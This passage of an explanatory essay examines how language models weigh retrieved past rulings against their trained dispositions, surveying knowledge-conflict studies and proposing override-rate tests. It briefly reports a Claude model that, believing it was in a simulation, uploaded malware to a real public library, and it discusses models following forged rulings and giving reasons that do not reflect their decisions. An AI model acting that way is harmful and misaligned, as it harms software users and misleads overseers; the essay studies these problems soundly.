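# Conflicts between a language model's trained dispositions and retrieved precedent in its context

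## What it would mean for a past ruling to govern a model's decision

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can also decide cases, such as whether a customer gets a refund, whether a post breaks a forum's rules, or whether a request is too dangerous to answer. Organisations usually want these decisions to be consistent, and one way to seek that is to give the model a searchable record of past rulings and tell it to decide new cases in line with them.

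Each decision depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusted. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from the weights alone, with nothing relevant in its input. Training leaves tendencies in the weights as well as facts. A trained disposition is a learned tendency to decide a kind of case one way, such as excusing late payers or refusing anything that mentions poison. The context is the text the model receives when it is used: its instructions, the new case, and any documents someone has supplied. Because the weights stay fixed during use, a ruling that a company made last week can reach the model only through the context until someone trains a new version on it.

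A model's trained dispositions and a past ruling often support the same decision, and then there is no need to ask which one determined it. The difficulty arises when they conflict.

### How a ruling reaches the model

The case record is a store of texts outside the model's weights. Retrieval finds the texts that resemble a new case and copies them into the context. In a common arrangement, a smaller model turns each stored ruling into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a new case comes in, the system turns its facts into a vector too and picks the few rulings whose vectors are closest to it in angle. It then adds those rulings to the context beside the instructions and the new case, and the main model writes its decision. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*,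 Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) imitated the last part of this process by giving models a written refund policy, a request, and three past cases presented as the output of a lookup tool.

This procedure adds a past ruling to the context as text, but nothing in it requires the model to use the ruling. The search also measures resemblance, which is a poor proxy for relevance. Two refund requests can share nearly every word and differ in the one fact that determines the outcome under the policy. Presumably for this reason, *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) includes a separate step after retrieval in which a person or a model classifies whether each retrieved case applies as a precedent.

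### What a ruling contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a typical judgment in common-law countries such as England and the United States into five parts: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning about that question, the court's answer to it, and the outcome (which side won). A case record usually needs only facts, outcome and reasons, with the court's answer counted among the reasons.

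The encyclopedia's example shows why the reasons matter. A trustee, who holds property for another person's benefit, wrongly gives it away. The beneficiary sues the recipient, and the court orders her to return the property because she received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying for it. The court bases its decision on those three facts. It also knows that she acted in good faith, but this does not change the decision. Someone who saw only the facts and the outcome would have to guess which facts the court relied on.

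They would also have to guess how broadly to read each decision. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a person falls ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court holds the manufacturer liable. The ruling could apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A court's reasoning, read as a whole, usually favours one level of generality, though sometimes it leaves the question open. Many case records for models are less detailed than a court judgment. Each past case that Yao and colleagues used consisted of a fact sheet and a one-line decision, so the model had to infer the reasons for the decision.

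### Precedent in law

A precedent is a past ruling that someone offers as a guide to, or a constraint on, a later similar case. Whether it guides or constrains depends on its authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into two kinds. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances of the ruling, such as who the judges were and how much time and evidence they had, give good reason to think it correct. It has practical authority if it partly makes the law, so that later courts must apply it because the earlier court decided it. Roughly, lawyers call a decision with only theoretical authority persuasive and one with practical authority binding.

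A court's rank determines which decisions bind it. A United States court of appeals binds the federal trial courts in its circuit. Most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions, but courts generally need not follow lower courts. In *The Methodology of Using Precedents*, Lundmark describes the duty as one of following earlier decisions unless something justifies a departure.

The common law requires judges to follow a binding decision even when it was wrong. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah for the view that this is the core of a system of precedent, which "constrains judges in some cases to follow decisions they do not agree with". An ordinary person, by contrast, may reuse last year's decision as a short cut but will reconsider it if they come to doubt it.

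A court can legitimately avoid following a precedent in two ways. It can distinguish the earlier case, which means declining to follow it because the present case differs in a relevant way. Suppose a later recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but relied on the gift by using it as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it, under a narrower rule that a recipient must return trust property she did not pay for unless she has relied on it to her disadvantage. Formally, the new rule only has to keep all the elements of the old one and be consistent with the result in the old case. A court with the power to do so can instead overrule the earlier decision, which deprives it of its force. To overrule, the court must at least believe that the earlier decision was wrong, and usually more, for instance that it was plainly wrong.

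### Why people want case records for AI

AI developers already write general rules for their models. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI has a Model Spec, which Lawfare said in August 2026 "reads like case law" in that it pairs principles with sample prompts and answers. But general rules leave much undecided, and Frazier (2026) points out in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* that no developer has formally adopted a process for settling hard cases in which the document's values conflict.

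In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much written rules leave open to interpretation. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five openly available models to judge whether chatbot responses in real conversations with people complied with each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On the rule that a response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, that happened in more than 85% of them.

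He and colleagues then took the five most contested rules and told the models how to read them, using twelve strategies adapted from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or for its purpose. They scored disagreement on each conversation by its entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), where p(y) is the share of judges giving verdict y. The score is zero when all five judges agree and, with logarithms to base 2, about 0.97 when they split three to two. Average disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no interpretive instruction. How much an instruction helped varied a lot by rule, and disagreement over the rule about humanity's benefit fell under only a few of the twelve strategies.

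Following precedent also limits how much courts' interpretations vary, and He and colleagues list it among the safeguards that AI training lacks. Their experiments tested redrafted rules and instructions for interpreting rules, but not precedent. The results show that interpretation needs some constraint, but not whether a record of cases would provide it.

The most worked-out plan for such a record comes from Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*. They collected 33 seed cases of people seeking legal advice, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data wants a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of response from a model would suit each case, from refusing to answer to giving specific legal facts, and what their choice depended on. For the game company, it depended on factors such as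 whether minors play the games and where the company operates. A language model then wrote variants of each case by changing such factors. Under the plan, members of the public would then rate the possible responses to each variant. Each finished entry pairs a case with a judgment about which responses are appropriate.

Because the repository stays outside the weights, different models can use the same one. That is an advantage, but it also means the repository's precedents can conflict with the dispositions each model already has.

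Caputo's article supplies the theory behind this kind of project. He argues that judges and language models both have to extend past patterns to new situations, and that training data is to a model what precedent is to a judge. If the comparison holds, retrieved case records are a second body of precedent, added to one already in the model's weights that nobody can look up or overrule. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, count case repositories among the methods that AI can borrow from legal interpretation, but caution that AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgments involved.

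Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose that each developer set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven full-time members to rule on hard cases and publish opinions. The opinions would serve both as training examples for the next model and as a live collection that a model consults while deciding. Training on a ruling changes the model's disposition, and if the training works, the conflict goes away. When a model only consults the ruling, its disposition stays the same, and the text in the context has to override it.

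### A test for governing

Training a model on a written norm does not ensure that the norm governs its decisions. In the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank declines to say that Claude always follows its constitution. The article describes a Claude model that wrongly concluded it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, arguably breaching one of the constitution's hard constraints. A test of whether a norm governs a model therefore has to examine the model's decisions.

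Suppose an electricity company uses a model to decide requests to waive late fees. When the model sees no past rulings, it waives the fee for anyone who was ill. The record contains a ruling that refused a waiver to a customer who had flu on the due date and mentioned it two weeks later. The company's reason was that illness excuses late payment only if the customer reports it before the due date. Another customer then requests a waiver because of bronchitis, which she reported ten days after the due date. The model's unaided decision is to waive the fee, but the ruling requires a refusal. A request is a conflict case when these two decisions differ.

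We can test whether the ruling governs by changing it while keeping the new customer's facts the same. With the original ruling in the context, the model should refuse to waive the fee. If we rewrite the ruling so that the company waived the flu customer's fee, on the ground that illness is an excuse whenever the customer reports it, the model should waive the new customer's fee too. Let D(x, r) be the model's decision on case x with ruling r in the context, and R(x, r) the outcome that r requires in x. The ruling governs if D(x, r) = R(x, r), and if the equation still holds when we replace r with a ruling that requires the opposite. Yao and colleagues ran this kind of test by holding a refund request fixed and switching the recorded decisions of the past cases between approval and denial.

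Three weaker relations between a ruling and a decision are easy to take for this one.

- Agreement. If the company had waived the flu customer's fee and the model waives the new one, the model has done what the record requires, but it would have done so with no record at all.
- Citation. The model can waive the fee and write that this accords with the company's past practice. It can also cite the ruling and distinguish it on something trivial, such as the new customer's politeness.
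- A nudge. Suppose the model waives the fee in ten tries out of ten without the ruling and in seven out of ten with it. The ruling had an effect, and the customer still probably gets the waiver.

The effect of a nudge is hardest to interpret in borderline cases, which the model decides differently on repeated tries anyway. A small nudge can turn an even split into a near-uniform result, making the ruling look decisive when the model had little inclination against it. Even that effect is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that precedent would be useful even if wrong decisions did not bind, because in some disputes the law supports more than one outcome and an earlier decision picks one. A record that settled only borderline cases would make a company's decisions more uniform, but it would not let the company correct a model that is confidently inclined against a ruling.

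A governing precedent also has to lose when it is not on point. The test therefore needs versions in which the right response is to leave the ruling aside:

| Ruling in the context | Decision on the bronchitis request, if precedent is working |
|---|---|
| Illness reported late, waiver refused | Refuse |
| Illness reported late, waiver granted, with reasons to match | Waive |
| A dispute about a faulty meter, waiver refused | Waive, as with no ruling |
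| Illness reported late, waiver refused, since overruled | Waive, as with no ruling |

A model that refused in the first, third and fourth rows would be following whatever outcome was in its context. This is a different failure from ignoring the record, and it may be worse.

Legitimate distinguishing complicates the scoring. If the new customer had been unconscious in hospital until after the due date, a sensible decision-maker could waive the fee and leave the old ruling intact, since the flu customer, unlike this one, could have reported in time. But the formal limits on distinguishing would also allow an exception for politeness. The rule "illness must be reported in time, unless the customer is polite" keeps the old elements and is consistent with the old result, at least if the flu customer was rude. So when a model departs from a ruling, someone has to judge whether the difference it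 relied on was relevant. One check is to put the same difference into a case where it would lead away from the model's preferred outcome, and see whether the model still treats it as important.

### Why overall agreement misleads

Suppose the company tests its model on 1,000 cases, each with an applicable ruling in the record. Without the rulings in its context, the model decides 900 of the cases as the rulings require. The other 100 are conflict cases. When the rulings are added to its context, the model decides all 900 the same way as before and follows the rulings in 20 of the 100 conflict cases.

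Overall agreement with the record is (900 + 20) / 1,000, or 92%. Without the record, it would have been 90%. The override rate, the share of conflict cases in which the model follows the ruling, is 20 / 100, or 20%. A company that saw only the 92% would probably think the record governed the model's decisions.

More generally, if a is the share of cases in which the unaided decision already matches and o is the override rate, overall agreement is a + (1 − a)o, provided the rulings never turn a match into a mismatch. Quite different models can have the same overall agreement. A model that matched the record unaided in only 600 of 1,000 cases, and followed it in 320 of the remaining 400, would also score 92%, with an override rate of 80%. Overall agreement is therefore weak evidence of the record's influence unless someone has also measured what the model does without it.

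Chance may explain some of the 20 apparent overrides. If some of the 100 cases are borderline, the model would sometimes reach the record's outcome on a second try without seeing the ruling. If it did so in 15 cases, the rulings would account for about 5 of the 20 overrides. A careful measurement therefore runs each case several times, with and without the ruling.

### Four premises

Anyone who claims that a retrieved record governs a model's decisions, and that people can see it doing so, relies on four premises:

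1. The system retrieves the right ruling.
2. In conflict cases, that ruling wins against the trained disposition.
3. It wins because it is relevant and valid.
4. The reasons the model states reflect what decided the case.

A past ruling can govern a model's decision only if retrieval puts it in the context. If the right ruling reaches the context in 80 of 100 conflict cases, and the model follows it in nine out of ten of those, the right ruling governs 72 decisions. In the 20 cases where retrieval fails, the model may have no ruling to follow, or may faithfully follow one that merely resembles the right one. Experiments in which researchers place the ruling in the context by hand don't test whether retrieval would have found it.

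The override rate measures how often retrieved text prevails over what a model learned in training. How to interpret it depends largely on the kind of conflict. A document that corrects a date conflicts with something the model learned as a fact, whereas a ruling that requires it to refuse a sick customer conflicts with a tendency to act. A model that accepts corrected dates may not follow such a ruling.

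Relevance and validity need a separate premise because a model could reach an override rate of 100% by always following the nearest ruling. It would then follow the ruling in the meter dispute, the overruled decision, and a forged ruling that someone had added to the store. The two premises can also conflict in practice, since training a model to defer more readily to its context may both raise its override rate and make it less selective about which rulings it follows.

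The premise about reasons could fail while the other three hold. The record would then govern the model's decisions, but nobody could tell from its explanations. The only way to find out would be to change the rulings and see whether the decisions changed. The problem is worse if the model's own decisions go into the record because, as Caputo notes, a judge's reasons inform the later decision-makers who use her case as precedent. If a model decided by disposition but explained itself by precedent, it would add a false account of why the case came out as it did, which could later be retrieved as authority.

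## When models believe a document over what they learned

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the text in a model's context and what the model learned in training. Most research on these conflicts concerns facts, because facts are easy to score. Researchers ask a model who directed a film, note the answer, then show it a document that names someone else and ask again. The share of questions on which the model adopts the document's answer is the factual counterpart of the override rate.

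The early results seemed to contradict each other. Experiments in 2021 suggested that models stuck to what they had learned in training, while experiments in 2023 suggested that they accepted almost any document they were given. Much of the difference came from how the experimenters constructed the conflict between the document and the training, and experimenters face the same choices when the document is a ruling.

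### Swapped names and fluent counter-evidence

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by swapping names. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", then asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany", which no longer appeared in the passage.

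Their main model was a version of T5, a text-generating model, which they had trained to answer questions with one retrieved passage beside each question. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly from the original passage. After the swap they counted how often it gave the original answer (p_o) and how often the substitute (p_s), and computed a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

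The ratio leaves out answers that match neither name. Among the remaining answers, 1 − M_R is the share that matches the name in the passage.

The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the model's training set and 1.5% on test questions whose answers had never appeared in training. On those test questions the model often gave some third answer, so the low figure doesn't mean that it read the passages well. One altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model answered "the oiled bird". Larger versions of T5 relied on memory more. The ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% for the smallest version, with 60 million weights, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion.

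If models treat retrieved rulings as they treat these passages, they will most often ignore rulings on the kinds of case that training covered most heavily. A model will presumably also discount rulings if its training paired questions with unhelpful retrieved text. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on lower-ranked passages, which less often contained the answer, it later ignored altered passages more often.

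Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, objected that real systems read many passages, not one. They used a model that reads 100 retrieved passages together, and swapped the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The memorization ratio fell to 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. When they swapped the answer in only a random half of those passages, so that the passages contradicted each other, the model relied on its memory and favored the original answer. It gave the original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25% on the first set, and 59% and 15% on the second.

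The model also relied on only a few passages. Changing the top-ranked quarter of them changed its answer on about 30% of questions, compared with 8% for a random quarter. Retrieved rulings that all agree should therefore override the model's trained disposition. If the rulings conflict, that disposition will probably decide the answer, and each ruling's search rank may matter more than the number of rulings on each side.

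Chen and colleagues also rewrote sentences to cancel the answer without supplying a new one, for instance by changing a claim that a football team won its division to say that it did not. When they negated every sentence that contained the answer, the model still gave it 71% of the time. This is weak evidence about current models, because they tested a 2022 model that mostly copied names out of passages. But it suggests checking whether a model notices a line saying that a ruling no longer applies.

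Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, raised a different objection. A swapped name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the old answer. If a sentence calls London the capital of the USA and goes on to mention the Washington Monument, a model has good reason to distrust it. They therefore built their conflicts in four steps:

1. They asked a model a question without any documents, and recorded its answer and the background it gave in support.
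2. They chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a whole passage in its favour.
3. A second model checked that each passage really supported its answer.
4. They dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background, since it evidently had no firm belief there.

The same models that had kept their answers when given passages with swapped names usually changed them when given the fluent passages. On questions about people, places and works, with two passages contradicting the model's answer and none supporting it, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model kept its answer despite a fluent passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the model's answer.

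Adding a supporting passage changed the results. With one passage for the model's own answer and one against it, ChatGPT kept its answer 43.0% of the time and GPT-4 65.4%. Even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones by two to one, GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time. The order of the passages affected some models. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. Order had little effect on GPT-4.

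A search of a case record will often return conflicting rulings. Suppose the electricity company's search finds one ruling that refused a waiver for an illness reported late and another that granted one on slightly different facts. On this evidence, a model inclined to waive the fee would tend to side with the second ruling, and it could cite that ruling as real authority. The model would have been much more likely to follow the first ruling if the search had returned only that one.

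### One document, a stated position, and an instruction

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the earlier studies disagreed because they examined different situations. In the first, the model sees one document and has not yet given an answer, and the outcome depends mostly on how coherent the document is. In the second, the model has already stated its own answer, or another passage supports that answer, and the outcome depends mainly on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the task itself determines which source the model should follow.

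On this account, Longpre's and Xie's single-source experiments test the same situation with documents of different quality. Xie's comparison of both kinds of passage on the same models supports this. However, the gap between the two sets of results was smaller than Jeripity Venkata's paper presents it. That paper says Longpre's models ignored the document about 47% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' table of the earlier results, the model accepted the substitute answer 47% of the time and kept the original 17% of the time. T5 had also trained on many of the questions that Longpre and colleagues tested, which could partly explain why it sometimes kept its original answers.

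Jeripity Venkata then tested five recent models on 450 factual questions, mostly about who made or directed creative works, in 9,970 calls. The questions fell into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. In the simplest condition, the model read one sentence flatly stating a wrong answer, then the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99.1% of the time.

To give the model a stated position, Jeripity Venkata put the model's earlier answer in the conversation as its previous reply, then added a message that said a new source disagreed, gave the same false sentence and repeated the question. Claude now followed the sentence 85.1% of the time. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

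| Model | Lone sentence | After committing, obscure subjects | After committing, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

Once they had committed to an answer, four of the five models were clearly less likely to follow the sentence when the subject was well known. In a regression, each one-unit increase in log page views lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31 to 40%, depending on the model. The effect for Gemini was small and didn't hold in every analysis.

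The way the model's earlier answer was presented also mattered. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time when the user's message gave that answer after "You said", but 84% of the time when the answer appeared as the model's own previous turn. Part of that drop may have another cause, because only the second version included a statement that a new source disagreed.

A second caution is that the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so a model that adopted a false sentence about an obscure film may have been giving up a guess. The results for well-known subjects are closer to a real conflict, and there Claude still adopted the lone false sentence 98.7% of the time.

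These results give fairly strong reason to expect that a model will readily follow a single ruling, even against its inclination, if it reads the ruling before saying anything about the case. It should be less likely to follow a ruling it reads after giving a decision. This would happen if a company asked for a provisional decision before retrieving rulings, or if a customer received a decision, found a contrary ruling and brought it up in the same conversation.

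The last condition varied only the instruction. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to answer only from the document, or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time. Under the second, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%. For every model except DeepSeek, the instruction made more difference than anything else in the study. How well a model had learned the fact still mattered under the second instruction. Llama adopted the false answer for 56% of obscure subjects and 27% of well-known ones.

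The documents in this experiment were single sentences that stated the answer outright, so a model could obey the instruction by copying a name. The result therefore may not mean that a company can get its model to follow the past rulings in its case records simply by instructing it to.

### When the task takes more than copying

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested the same conflict in several tasks. They first looked for questions on which a model gave the same answer across reworded prompts and rejected the alternative. For example, a model might answer that the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, came from a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. A contradicting passage might give a plausible cause, such as Mars's gravity, or an implausible one, such as a dance party. The researchers compared how models handled contradicting passages and passages that agreed with their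 answers.

Contradiction hardly mattered when the task was to copy the sentence that answered the question, but it mattered a great deal when the model had to work out an answer from the passage. All six models did worse on passages that contradicted their beliefs than on passages that agreed with them, although they were instructed to ignore those beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strongest model, had the largest loss, with accuracy about 31 percentage points lower on implausible passages than on agreeing ones.

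The reverse instruction failed too. Sun and colleagues told the models to answer from their own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

GPT-5.2 departed from its instructions in both directions, whereas GPT-5.5 followed Jeripity Venkata's almost perfectly. The studies used different materials as well as different models. Sun and colleagues used full passages, and many of their questions have more than one defensible answer in real sources. Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence on its own, and warned of errors when the model was supposed to ignore it.

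Applying a ruling is more like the harder task. The ruling about the flu customer doesn't contain the words "refuse the bronchitis customer", so a model has to find the reason, see that it covers bronchitis and draw the conclusion. Its own inclination can affect each step. An instruction to follow the rulings should therefore help a lot, but probably less than the near-perfect compliance with single sentences would suggest. An instruction only to "consider" past rulings leaves open whether they should override the model's inclination, so that inclination can have more influence.

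Sun and colleagues also tested whether explanations make a contradicting passage more effective. They extended some passages with a rationale for why the model's belief was wrong and, as a control, repeated others until they were about as long. Both changes improved performance when the task was to rely on the passage, and repetition did about as well as the rationale or better. A ruling that gives reasons may similarly influence a model more than a bare outcome partly because it makes the same point at greater length. To isolate the effect of the reasons, an experiment would need to compare that ruling with one of equal length that only restates the outcome.

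Researchers often measure override rates by having one model grade another's answers, but the grader can mark an answer wrong even when it follows the document. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and the question was whether one can treat a toothache at home. A model answered yes, which was correct according to the passage, and repeated the passage's remedies. The grader, GPT-4o, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The human graders agreed with one another at 0.90. A model that grades whether decisions followed a harsh ruling could similarly mark a faithful application as an error because of its result.

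### How firmly the model holds its answer

The memorization ratio records only which answer wins. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two finer measures, based on the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

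where the sum runs over all answers a. Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer when the model reads c, and p(a | q) is its probability averaged over all the contexts under study. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities at their average, and grows as it moves them further away. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score of the contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

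χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q)

Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people who could have directed a film, and the model is equally likely to read "Ann directed it" or "Ben directed it". If the film is obscure, the model usually names whichever director the sentence names, but if it is a famous film that Ann directed, the model usually names Ann regardless of the sentence. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

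| | Obscure film | Famous film |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Ann" after the Ann sentence | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "Ann" after the Ben sentence | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Average probability of "Ann" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Persuasion score of the Ann sentence | 0.368 | 0.051 |
| Persuasion score of the Ben sentence | 0.368 | 0.029 |
| Susceptibility | 0.368 | 0.040 |

The first persuasion score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.368. The model is roughly nine times as susceptible on the obscure film as on the famous one.

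The famous film example also shows why a persuasion score can't replace an override rate. The Ben sentence scores above zero, but the model still answers "Ann" 82% of the time. The Ann sentence scores higher, even though it only reinforces the model's existing answer. A ruling could likewise have a positive persuasion score without ever changing a decision.

Du and colleagues computed the scores for Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights, on 122 kinds of factual question. Contexts were more persuasive when they mentioned the subject of the question. On yes-or-no questions, assertive sentences ("Definitely, the capital is ...") were more persuasive than less assertive ones. In the model they examined most closely, susceptibility was lower for subjects that appeared more often in the training data. By analogy, a ruling should influence a decision most when it addresses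 the matter being decided, states its result assertively, and concerns a kind of case that was rare in the training data.

Persuasion scores were less informative for yes-or-no questions, which most resemble decisions. In 59% of topics, contexts that persuaded the model on open questions had significantly higher scores than contexts that did not. For yes-or-no questions, this was true in 34% of topics.

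Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, studied how a model's choice between its own answer and a document's depends on its confidence in its own answer and on how far the document departs from the truth. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, news and Olympic records, and altered the answer in each supporting document by varying amounts. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and altered names ranged from slight changes ("Rob Greene" for "Bob Green") to comical ones ("Blob Lawnface").

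Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. The reference answer was 30 mg. The model adopted the document's answer when it was 30 mg or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg. Across the whole set of questions, models adopted a document's answer less often the further it was from the correct answer, and the more probability they had given their own answer beforehand.

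The six models differed widely. When the model had been right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When they had been wrong and the document was correct, both accepted it about 90% of the time, so Opus was better at telling good documents from bad ones, not just less likely to accept documents in general. These models saw a single document and had not committed to an answer, yet they resisted far more than the models Jeripity Venkata tested. The extreme alterations and the age of the models probably explain some of that difference.

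So a model may not follow even a lone ruling if it seems extreme. Suppose a forum's model would suspend a first-time spammer for one day. It might readily follow a ruling that imposed a three-day suspension but not one that imposed a permanent ban. The effect of confidence is a bigger problem for anyone who wants past rulings to govern decisions, because it suggests that rulings will mostly settle borderline cases and have the least effect where the model is confidently inclined the other way.

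Being confident in an answer, however, is different from having learned only one answer. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied facts on which the training data itself disagrees, using questions about static facts, facts that change over time, and disputable facts that depend on viewpoint. In her lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026), one of the researchers reports that altered documents shifted models more on static facts than on facts that change often, although one might expect changeable facts to be the easiest to update. A fact's changeability predicted resistance more consistently than its popularity did.

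Jeripity Venkata looked for the same pattern and didn't find it. The study used the number of times editors had revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, as a sign of changeability, and found no link with resistance after accounting for popularity. Its questions were mostly about things that don't change, such as who directed a film, so both results may be right for the questions they're based on.

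Most disputes that need a ruling are closer to the disputable facts. For example, people disagree about whether illness excuses a late payment, and a model's training data presumably contains both views. If the DYNAMICQA result carries over, rulings on such questions will be less likely to change a model's answer than experiments with film directors suggest. This seems to conflict with the finding that models defer more when they are unsure, and nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger when the document is a ruling.

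### How much depends on the model and the wording

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a company can measure its model's deference once and rely on the figure. The researchers tested 31 open models with prompts that state a false fact and then ask about it, such as one that calls London the capital of Poland. Across all the models, larger ones kept the memorized answer more often. Many models also kept it more often when asked about frequently mentioned countries, but this effect vanished in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they had learned even the rarer capitals thoroughly.

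The later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason, affected model families differently. Instruction training raised the rate of memorized answers by about 21 percentage points on average for the Ministral-3 family, while post-training lowered it by about 13 for Qwen3. An organisation that replaces its model with a new version may therefore find that the same record influences the new version more or less strongly than it did the old one.

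Wording mattered more than either. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed only how the prompt asked for the answer, for example by replacing a plain question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of ...". In one Qwen3 model, this changed the rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. One Pythia model accepted the false statement 29% of the time, but 93% of the time when an unrelated paragraph about plant cells was placed between the statement and the question. Similar filler made several newer models accept the false statement less often.

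Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage that elaborated on it was the only change that shifted all 31 models in the same direction. This agrees with Xie's result and gives some support to writing rulings out in full. The other results suggest that an override rate from a single prompt is little better than anecdotal evidence. A careful tester would phrase the request for a decision in several ways and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

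Artificial conflicts may also overstate how much models resist documents in general. Augenstein describes a dataset her group built from real search results for claims that needed fact-checking. Conflicts with the model's knowledge were rarer there than in artificial datasets, and models rejected the documents less often. Models made more use of documents that were assertive and direct, or that closely resembled the claim, and were less faithful to long documents. A short ruling plainly about the same kind of case should therefore influence a model more than a long judgment whose decisive sentence comes near the end.

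In all of these experiments, the model is asked to state something, but Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, also asked it to do something. They used three small Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. When given a statement that contradicted what they had learned, the models mostly kept to memory on questions about national capitals but mostly accepted the statement on questions about past Olympic winners, which are less widely known.

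The researchers then had the models write short Python programs. For each program, they told the model that one of the functions or operators it had used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. When the models rewrote the programs, they still used the deprecated item in the great majority of cases. They did this most often when the notice concerned an operator, which is somewhat reasonable because Python is unlikely to remove an operator. When the notice also named a replacement function, the largest model often used both the old function and the new one.

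The larger models followed the notices more than the smallest did, although on the factual questions larger models had relied more on memory. A tendency measured on facts may therefore not carry over to behaviour, even within one family of models. These models are small and old by current standards, and stronger ones would surely do better on such simple notices. But writing code in a familiar way is partly a habit, like a trained disposition, and a ruling that a model should stop excusing late payers is more like a deprecation notice than a false sentence about a film.

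## How memory and context compete inside the model

All of these experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also read the numbers the model computes in between, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. They can then investigate why the model follows a document on one question but not on the next, and whether any part of the model could make it follow a binding ruling over its own inclination.

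### How a model scores an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and write one token at a time. Nearly all are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and revise those vectors in a series of layers. Pythia-1.4b, one of the smaller Pythia models, has 24 layers.

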